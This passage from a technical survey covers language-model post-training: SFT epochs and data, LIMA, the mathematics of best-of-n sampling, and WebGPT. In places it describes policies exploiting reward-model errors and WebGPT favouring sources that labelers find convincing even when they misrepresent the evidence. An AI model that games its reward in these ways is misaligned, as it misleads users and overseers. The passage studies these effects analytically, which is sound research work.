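An epoch is one pass through the training examples. For chat models, a rising loss on held-out examples is an unreliable sign of too many epochs, although it is the usual one. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, even though the validation loss showed overfitting after the first, because reward model scores and human ratings improved with more training. This is probably because the loss measures how well the model predicts the exact words of one demonstration, so a model that becomes confident in a different good answer has a higher loss even if its answers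 are no worse. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final SFT model by its reward model score, so the preference data had already influenced the baseline against which PPO was compared. PPO started from a separate model, trained for two epochs with some pre-training text mixed in.

More recently, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested the effect of extra epochs in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, training models on 5,000 examples for each of four business tasks. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose through eight, while an AI judge's score on the trained task held steady or improved. But general instruction-following often got worse. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as length limits, one 8-billion-parameter model trained on customer support fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. New examples lowered the loss more than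 repeating old ones did. The researchers recommend about two epochs.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) recommend much more repetition for long step-by-step reasoning. With the number of training updates fixed at 51,200, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw 1,600 examples 32 times averaged 39% on three mathematics and science benchmarks, while the same model trained once on 51,200 examples averaged 17%. Much of the difference arose because the model trained for one epoch often failed to finish its responses. Only 24% of them ended within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

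The two projects' results conflict less than their recommendations do. In both, validation loss rose with repetition without a matching drop in performance on the trained task. However, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition caused no more forgetting than one pass over the larger dataset, so the damage that O'Neill and colleagues measured may depend on how narrow the training data is.

### The demonstrations behind InstructGPT

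Many later projects followed InstructGPT's order of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward model training and PPO. Developers can repeat the last two stages with answers from the newest policy.

The first stage used 12,725 training prompts, of which labelers wrote 11,295 and customers 1,430. About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote the answers. The median answer was 18 tokens long for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Including the validation set, the answers total about 600,000 tokens. Training the largest SFT model took about a twelfth as much computation as training with PPO.

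Labelers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, but they preferred the PPO models to both. They chose the largest InstructGPT model over the SFT model of the same size in 73% of comparisons. This gap reflects more than the training algorithm, because PPO also used labelers' rankings for 33,000 further prompts.

The small set of demonstrations still produced a better model than much larger collections of academic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0, and the resulting models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model. Those collections were weighted toward tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. These two tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

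### LIMA and the claim that 1,000 examples are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform with supervised fine-tuning alone. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

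LIMA fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. Training ran for 15 epochs. Held-out loss didn't track quality here either, so they chose a checkpoint by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs.

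On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so people preferred LIMA's answer outright in fewer than 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4. The DaVinci003 result doesn't show that preference training is unnecessary, because the two models started from different base models. A fair test would have compared LIMA with and without preference training.

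The smaller experiments support the hypothesis better. LIMA could hold a conversation with no dialogues in its fine-tuning data, but it failed in 15 of 42 turns. With 30 example dialogues added, it failed in 1 of 46. In another experiment, ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses on a six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference to the rating, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point.

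Ratings like these can miss what more data improves. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. They also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model 0.24% of the time.

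Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They measure how much information has to be added to a model for it to reach a given score, as the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the model's weights:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

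$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the weights. The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. With models that had only been pre-trained, reaching the best scores typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude.

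On this account, the ability is largely within reach after pre-training, but bringing it out can take a lot of data. That fits both LIMA's quick gains in style and the slower gains in mathematics. A thousand examples can produce a pleasant chat model, but the base model could learn to do much more with further training data.

### The limit of imitation

SFT trains a model to match its demonstrators. If $p$ is the distribution of their answers, the expected loss on whole answers is

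$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log\pi(y \mid x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the demonstrations, doesn't depend on the model. The loss is therefore lowest when $\pi = p$. If 30% of the demonstrators explain the moon landing badly, the ideal model under this loss does so 30% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues' results are similar. Labelers gave the top overall score to 23% of the human-written summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them, and 45% of those from the PPO model of the same size.

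A model can do somewhat better than its average demonstrator without any preference data. In the example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces bad explanations from 30% to about 16%, since $0.3^2/(0.3^2+0.7^2) \approx 0.16$. But a lower temperature only makes common answers more common, so if 70% of the explanations were bad, the same setting would raise that to 84%. Filtering with an accurate score helps in both cases. Keeping the better of two samples leaves 9% bad explanations in the first case and 49% in the second.

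The SFT loss also treats every token alike, a weakness that filtering doesn't fix. Suppose a model gives the correct year of the landing a probability of 0.6 and a wrong year 0.4. The loss on that token is 0.51. It is also 0.51 if the model gives "astronauts", the word in the training answer, 0.6 and "crew" 0.4, although only the wrong year could mislead anyone. If the best of twenty explanations contains a wrong year, filtered fine-tuning makes that year more likely along with everything else in the answer.

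Another problem with SFT, noted by Stiennon and colleagues, is that the model learns to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, including kinds of mistakes that the demonstrations may never contain. Filtering reduces this mismatch because the model trains on its own answers.

### How much better tuning achieves

Some of the apparent advantage of later stages comes from weak SFT baselines. When OpenAI's researchers tuned the number of epochs and the sampling temperature for WebGPT, a web-browsing model from 2021, they closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, changing the number of epochs alone more than doubled accuracy.

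Better data can matter as much as better settings. Chang and colleagues built Rufus-Air from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. They compared their SFT checkpoint with the developer's official release, which had gone through reinforcement learning as well as SFT. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions, AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

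| Benchmark | Official release, with RL | Rufus-Air, SFT only | Rufus-Air, all eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.0 | 88.3 | 95.4 |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 57.8 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.5 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| GPQA | 73.9 | 68.2 | 75.6 |

SFT alone beat the official release on four of the five benchmarks. The later stages added another 19 points on IFBench and 7 on GPQA. They didn't improve AIME, where the small declines are within the noise. A good first stage can therefore beat another team's full pipeline and still leave plenty of room for reinforcement learning to improve the model.

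The comparison also makes imitation look slightly more effective than it is. Many of the demonstrations came from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the SFT checkpoint indirectly gained some of the benefit of that training.

### Where the answers come from now

People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, and in 2023 Meta was still collecting annotations for the first stage of Llama 2, stopping at 27,540. By 2026, models write most SFT answers. Lambert describes the usual method as starting with good prompts, often from people, asking a strong model for variations, and having the same or another strong model answer them. People still write examples for unfamiliar or specialized work, such as healthcare and law.

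SFT datasets have grown much larger. Lambert puts the SFT data for Tülu 3, from 2024, at about 300 million tokens, and the reasoning data for Olmo 3, a year later, at about 20 billion. Chang and colleagues combined 17 public datasets into 9.01 million examples with 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion counted toward the loss after masking. Those 27.0 billion are more than 40,000 times the number of answer tokens in InstructGPT's demonstrations. Mathematics and coding-agent tasks made up 19% of the examples but 49% of the counted tokens, because their answers were longer. Benchmark scores leveled off within the first of three epochs, so the additional data didn't require more passes.

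Developers often filter these answers before training on them. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model whose SFT data consists of solutions and tool-use records verified by execution. O'Neill and colleagues had a model draft each answer, an evaluator grade it and explain what was wrong, and the model revise it until it passed. Filtering SFT data is close to filtered fine-tuning, except that the answers often come from a stronger model than the one being trained. The first stage now often includes a version of the filtering used in the last stage, so a later round of filtering probably adds less than it did in 2022.

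The filter's own contribution is less clear. Kopiczko and colleagues split one model's solutions to mathematics problems by whether the final answer was correct, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each half. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for the one trained on correct answers, and the two were close on AIME. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, where even a failed attempt contains useful reasoning. If so, a correctness filter has the drawback of removing many of the hardest problems from the training data.

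## From 2020: the mathematics of choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of answers in a way that depends only on $n$, the starting model's probabilities and how the reward model ranks all possible answers, whether or not that ranking is right. One short formula gives how far the distribution moves from the starting model, and another gives how often a best-of-n answer scores higher than one from the starting model. Both formulas are also relevant to filtering, in which developers fine-tune a model on selected answers to try to reproduce the best-of-n distribution.

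### Distance and win rate

Rank all answers to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one. An answer at the 90th percentile has $u = 0.9$. If every single answer is rare and no two have the same score, the $u$ of one random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The density for a single sample is 1, and the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is therefore

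$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

since the second integral equals $-1/n$.

The chance that the selected answer outscores one fresh sample is the average of $u$ under the same density, $\int_0^1 u \cdot nu^{n-1}\,du = n/(n+1)$. The same result follows without calculus, because each of the $n+1$ samples, including the fresh one, is equally likely to score highest. The fresh sample therefore outscores the selected answer with probability $1/(n+1)$.

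| $n$ | KL divergence | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

Most of the gain in win rate comes from the first few samples. Going from 16 samples to 64 takes four times as much computation and moves the distribution considerably further from the original model's, but adds less than five percentage points to the win rate. These wins are measured by the reward model's own score, and people may judge the same answers differently.

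Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL formula in a footnote in 2020, without a derivation, and used it to compare best-of-n with PPO. They tried up to 2,048 samples per post, for which the formula gives 6.6. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved farther from the supervised model. Other researchers adopted the formula as if it were exact. For instance, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) lists the formula's value of 3.17 for best-of-64 in the same column as a sample-based estimate of 0.55 for a model fine-tuned on human summaries.

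### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

A small example shows where the formula goes wrong. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which has probability $0.5^4 = 0.06$. It returns A or B if no sample is C, which has probability $0.8^4 = 0.41$. That leaves 0.35 for B and 0.59 for C. The divergence is

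$$0.0625\ln\frac{0.0625}{0.5} + 0.3471\ln\frac{0.3471}{0.3} + 0.5904\ln\frac{0.5904}{0.2} \approx 0.56,$$

compared with 0.64 from the formula.

The derivation assumed that answers are infinitely fine-grained, but in this example A occupies every percentile from 0 to 50. Best-of-4 favors the upper end of that range, and the formula counts this as divergence even though the whole range is one answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is always an upper bound on the true divergence, assuming a finite number of possible answers with no two scores equal. The error can become large. In the example, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 5$, or 1.61, however many samples one draws, because best-of-n can at most return C every time. At $n = 64$, the formula gives almost twice that.

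Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and show that $n/(n+1)$ is also an upper bound on the win rate. In the example, best-of-4 wins 77% of the time. Even with unlimited samples it would win only 90%, because a fifth of the fresh samples would also be C and tie.

For long answers, the KL formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the chance that two independent samples are identical. If that chance is one in a million, the error at $n = 64$ is below 0.01. For prompts with one obvious short answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose at around 20 samples from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Published comparisons that use the formula can overstate how far best-of-n moves from the original model, but can't understate it. Any such error would strengthen Stiennon and colleagues' finding about PPO,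 because the true gap would be larger than the one they reported.

### The optimum, and an exact way to sample from it

The KL-penalized objective behind RLHF has the optimum $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

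Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. Any other policy therefore loses $\beta$ times its divergence from the optimum.

With $\beta = 1$, the three answers get weights of $0.5$, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.2e^2 \approx 1.48$. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

Classical rejection sampling accepts an answer with probability $\exp((r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta)$ and draws from this distribution exactly. Accepted answers appear in proportion to $\pi_0(y)\exp((r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta)$. The factor $\exp(-r_{\max}/\beta)$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels, which leaves $\pi^*$. In the example, this rule accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% and C always. It accepts 38% of all samples, so each accepted answer takes 2.6 draws on average.

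The procedure needs the highest possible score, which nobody knows for real answers, and it can be very slow. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the program accepts an answer with a score of 0 about once in 22,000 tries, so it wastes most of its computation when nearly all of a model's answers score close to 0.

Liu and colleagues developed statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), which trains the policy on preference pairs using the DPO loss or a similar one. They argue that the answers in those pairs should come from the optimal policy, because DPO's estimate of that policy assumes they do. To approximate this, they sample 64 answers per prompt from a 770-million-parameter SFT model and select 8 by rejection sampling with $\beta = 0.5$. An 11-billion-parameter reward model then labels which answer in each pair is better. On held-out human comparisons, this model picked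 the answer people preferred 73% of the time for Reddit summaries and 70% for assistant dialogues.

RSO did better than DPO trained directly on the human pairs. It also beat SLiC, an earlier method that builds its pairs from ordinary SFT samples, in evaluations by a reward model, language-model judges and human raters. The comparison with SLiC is better evidence of the effect of rejection sampling, because both methods used the same reward model to label pairs and differed mainly in how they chose the answers, while the comparison with DPO also changed the labels. Unlike filtered fine-tuning, RSO trains on the worse answer in each pair as well as the better one.

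An approximation that needs less computation always stops after $n$ samples. In the tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026), it returns one of the $n$ answers at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. With one sample this is the same as sampling from the starting model, and as $n$ grows it approaches the optimum. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls this method soft best-of-N and bounds its divergence from the starting model by $\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\exp(-R_{\max}/\beta)}$, where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The bound approaches zero for large $\beta$, when the choice is nearly uniform, and $\log n$ for small $\beta$.

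| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Soft best-of-4, $\beta = 1$ | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.56 |

### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-4 has a higher average reward than the optimum in the table, but it also moves farther from the starting model. On the penalized objective with $\beta = 1$, the optimum scores 1.03, best-of-3 scores 1.00, best-of-4 scores 0.97 and the starting model scores 0.70. Best-of-4 scores slightly lower than best-of-3 because the fourth sample increases the penalty more than the reward.

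A fairer comparison holds the divergence fixed. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.72 gives the optimum the same divergence as best-of-4, 0.56. Its average reward is then 1.55, the highest possible for any policy that close to the starting model, compared with 1.53 for best-of-4.

There is a neat reason for this. When scores are continuous, best-of-n gives an answer the probability density $\pi_0(y)\,nF(y)^{n-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the answer's percentile. Dai and Du point out that this is the same as

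$$\pi_0(y)\;n\exp\!\big((n-1)\log F(y)\big),$$

which is the exact optimum for a different reward, $\log F(y)$, with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. So best-of-n solves the RLHF problem perfectly, but for the logarithm of the percentile instead of the score. Drawing more samples has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

The effect of the substitution depends on the scores. If the reward of C in the example were 10 instead of 2, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ would return C 99.97% of the time. Best-of-4 would still return it 59% of the time, because the order hasn't changed. This is a defect only if the size of the gap is meaningful. A reward model trained only on comparisons may poorly estimate how much better one answer is than another, in which case ignoring the size is a reasonable precaution.

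If the aim is to win comparisons, only an answer's percentile $u$ matters, and best-of-n is nearly optimal. For continuous scores, the policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence weights each answer by $\exp(tu)$ for some constant $t$. At best-of-4's divergence of 0.64, that policy wins 80.4% of the time and best-of-4 wins 80.0%. At $n = 16$, the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point. Beirami and colleagues found a similarly small gap in a three-answer example, although the two policies gave the answers quite different probabilities.

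They also looked at a rule that samples until an answer reaches a fixed score. If a share $w$ of the model's answers reach it, the rule takes $1/w$ samples on average, has a divergence of $\log(1/w)$ from the starting model and wins $1 - w/2$ of comparisons. With a threshold that a quarter of answers reach, it takes four samples on average, the same number as best-of-4, and wins 87.5% of comparisons instead of 80%. But its divergence is 1.39 instead of 0.64. If the threshold is lowered until the divergence is also 0.64, the win rate falls to 74%. A fixed threshold is therefore better when the number of samples is limited, and best-of-n is better for staying close to the starting model.

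### Coverage

Best-of-n can raise the probability of an answer at most $n$-fold, because an answer is at most $n$ times as likely to appear among $n$ samples as in one. If the starting model writes an excellent proof once in 10,000 tries, best-of-64 returns it less than 1% of the time, however accurate the score. Researchers use the term coverage for how well the starting model's samples include the answers a better policy would give.

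With a perfect score, poor coverage would only mean drawing more samples. With an imperfect one, more samples also bring in more answers whose scores are wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how these two effects combine. They consider a single prompt, with a true reward that nobody observes and a reward model that estimates it. Both lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The error $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared difference between the two, over answers from the starting model. They compare any method with a good policy $\pi^*$, here any policy one would like to match, and define its coverage coefficient as

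$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

A larger $C$ means worse coverage. For a policy that always returned C in the three-answer example, the coefficient would be $1/0.2 = 5$.

A reward model can have a small average error and still lead best-of-n to pick bad answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are worthless and should score 0, but the reward model scores them 1, higher than any other answer, and scores the rest correctly. The mean squared error is only 0.01, yet best-of-4 returns a worthless answer 4% of the time, best-of-64 47% of the time, and best-of-256 92% of the time. Researchers have measured such declines in answer quality as n grows with real reward models.

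No method can avoid this problem entirely. Huang and colleagues show that for any method there are cases where its average true reward falls short of the good policy's by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, no matter how many samples it draws. For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$R_{\max}\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2},$$

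provided that $n$ is at least a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$. The part that shrinks with $n$ is the risk of missing good answers, and the part that grows is the risk of choosing an overrated one. At the best $n$, the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the limit for all methods is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001, apart from constants. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n really does this badly for every $n$, so a more careful proof wouldn't remove the gap.

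The gap disappears under a stricter assumption called uniform coverage, which requires the largest ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over all answers to be moderate, instead of the average ratio. The largest ratio can be much larger than the average. If the good policy gives one answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the starting model gives it 1 in a million, and the two otherwise agree almost exactly, the average ratio is about 2 and the largest is 1,000.

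For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the two kinds of coverage are equal. The natural target policy is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. If 10% of the starting model's answers are correct, this policy makes each correct answer ten times as likely, so the average ratio and the largest ratio are both 10. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is then close to the best possible.

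For the harder cases, Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large ratios more heavily. The solution multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that is zero below a cutoff score and rises linearly above it, whereas the factor under the KL penalty rises exponentially. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the resulting probabilities are 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46. Sampling from this solution takes a number of draws roughly proportional to $R_{\max}/\beta$, whereas rejection sampling from the KL optimum can take a number exponential in $R_{\max}/\beta$. They prove that the method reaches the $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ limit up to a constant, and that this guarantee still holds as $n$ grows.

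Their experiments show a smaller advantage than the theory might suggest. On mathematics and science questions, with 8,192 samples per question and four reward models, the new method tended to be more accurate than best-of-n, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n reduced a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1% compared with 12.4%. Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for their method but fixed $n$ at a very large value, so the comparison favors their method. They attribute the small differences to the tasks, which all have right and wrong answers.

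### When the goal is to win comparisons

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which shares an author with the 2025 results, returns to the question with different assumptions. It measures success by the win rate against the starting model instead of the average true reward, and it measures the reward model's error by how often that model orders two of the starting model's answers wrongly. This error measure suits best-of-n better than squared error does, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. It is also closer to what developers can check, because they have comparisons and no true numerical reward.

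Coverage takes a new form as well. Let $\mathcal{E}_M$ be the part of the good policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the starting model's, added up over all answers:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \sum_y \max\!\big(\pi^*(y) - M\pi_0(y),\,0\big).$$

If $\mathcal{E}_{50}$ is 0.02, all but 2% of the good policy's probability lies within 50 times the starting model's. Answers with a huge ratio between the two probabilities hardly matter if the good policy rarely gives them.

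Sriraman and Block show that when the pairwise error is $\varepsilon$, best-of-n falls short of the good policy's win rate by at most the order of $n\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}_M$, where $M = n/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This holds for every $n$ and for any good policy that gives only answers the starting model can produce. They also prove a lower limit on the shortfall of any method, assuming that no single answer has a noticeable probability, which is a fair idealization for long answers. Best-of-n with the right $n$ matches that limit up to the logarithm.

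This is consistent with the 2025 theorems, which rely on rare answers that have a large effect on average reward but barely change a win rate. Which analysis applies depends on the developers' goal. Win rate is a sensible goal for a chat model that people compare with its rivals. But it counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss, so the 2025 results are more relevant where rare disasters matter.

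Developers have to find the best $n$ for a real reward model by experiment, because neither analysis provides it. If we ignore the unknown constant, the bound $n\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ passes 1 at 22 samples even for a reward model that misorders only 1% of pairs. A shortfall in win rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from that point on. The bounds describe how the risks grow, but they cover the worst case, in which the reward model's mistakes fall on exactly the answers that selection picks.

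Best-of-n can still get worse with too many samples under the new assumptions. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw $n$ answers and return a random one from the top $n/M$, for example one of the top 16 out of 64 with $M = 4$. Increasing $n$ then identifies the top quarter more precisely instead of selecting answers with more extreme scores, and the guarantee no longer weakens as $n$ grows. Developers still have to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method where developers can tune $n$.

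## 2021 and 2022: OpenAI and Anthropic use filtering beside reinforcement learning

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both used reward models for best-of-n as well as for PPO. OpenAI found best-of-n clearly better for a web-browsing model, while Anthropic came to favor PPO for a chat assistant. Neither project trained a model on the answers its reward model had picked. The closest example was text-davinci-002, a commercial model that OpenAI fine-tuned on answers its labelers had rated highly. For most of 2022, many outside researchers thought it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

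### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. At each step, the model reads a summary of the browser's state and issues a command, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer based on the passages it has quoted. A base model doesn't know these commands, so the researchers first collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

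Labelers then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers. About 16,000 were for training the reward model, and the rest were for evaluation. Each comparison took about ten minutes, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. Labelers judged whether the quoted sources supported each claim, which was easier and less subjective than checking the facts themselves.

The researchers used the reward model to train the imitation model further with PPO, and also to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers sampled from the imitation model. With the 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answer to it 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the PPO model was hardly better than sampling them from the imitation model, so the researchers left PPO out of the final system. People preferred the final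 system's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons why best-of-64 did better. It uses far more computation per answer. It can also compare what 64 sessions found, which helps because the web is unpredictable and a single session has to choose each link before seeing the page. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation models and best-of-n, so PPO may have exploited its mistakes more easily. Finally, unlike best-of-n, PPO needs tuning. Each PPO iteration took hours, and the researchers used human evaluations to help decide when to stop.

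Only the last two reasons would clearly apply to filtered fine-tuning. A model trained on the best of 64 answers still browses only once per question when people use it, so it loses the extra computation and the hindsight. One round of filtered fine-tuning would therefore probably have fallen short of the 68%.

Combining the two methods added little because both optimize the same score, and because PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. The researchers stopped training the largest model at a KL divergence of about 12 from the imitation model, summed over a browsing session, while the divergence for best-of-64 can't exceed 3.17. PPO moved the model much farther than best-of-64 but improved it less, which is consistent with what Stiennon and colleagues had found for summaries.

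Careful tuning of the imitation model had already narrowed its gap with PPO, so both percentages would have been higher against a weaker baseline.

### Why 68% and not 98.5%

The reward model would score the best of 64 answers above a newly sampled one 98.5% of the time, according to the $n/(n+1)$ formula, but people preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time.

Some of the difference is noise in the labels. WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's. At that rate, if all pairs were equally hard, an individual labeler would have chosen the answer the reward model selected only about 83% of the time, even if most labelers preferred that answer in every pair. The evaluation also counted ties as half a win, which pulls every result toward 50%.

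A larger part of the difference probably comes from the formula, which counts even a tiny lead as a win. On the Bradley–Terry scale that WebGPT's reward model uses, a lead of only 0.75 points means a 68% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scored answer. If the best of 64 answers always led a fresh one by 0.75 points, a perfectly accurate reward model would always rank it higher but predict that people would choose it only 68% of the time. This effect overlaps with the noise, since labelers disagree most about answers of similar quality.

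The reward model also makes mistakes, and picking the highest of 64 scores favors answers it overrates. To allow for this, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the answers that the first one selected. They didn't need a new batch of answers for every value of $n$. Suppose the first reward model ranks $N$ answers to a question from 1, the lowest, to $N$, the highest, and the second gives the answer in place $k$ a score of $v_k$. The average score of a best-of-$n$ answer under the second reward model, as Nakano and colleagues show, is then

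$$\frac{1}{\binom{N}{n}}\sum_{k=n}^{N}\binom{k-1}{n-1}\,v_k.$$

$N$ answers can form $\binom{N}{n}$ different groups of $n$. The answer ranked $k$-th from the bottom is the best in $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of them, because the other $n-1$ must come from the $k-1$ answers below it. With four answers and $n=2$, the top answer gets a weight of 3/6, the second 2/6, the third 1/6 and the lowest 0.

This estimate predicted human preferences well up to $n=64$. This suggests that most of the shortfall came from close answers and ordinary reward model errors, not from flaws that labelers noticed and both reward models missed. The researchers expected the estimate to become too optimistic for much larger $n$, because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models share.

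They also used the second reward model to estimate how much sampling to use. For a fixed amount of computation per answer, some sampling usually worked better than using all the computation on a larger model, but too much sampling was wasteful. Efficient combinations were 4 samples at 760 million parameters, 16 at 13 billion and 64 at 175 billion. Collecting more demonstrations instead would have been expensive. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, so a gain of 0.75 would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations, if the trend held that far.

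Neither method directly rewarded truth, because labelers judged whether sources supported an answer. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick sources that labelers will find convincing, even when they give an unfair picture of the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best-of-64 model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. In one false answer, about wishes made in dreams, the model said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

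### Anthropic's assistant

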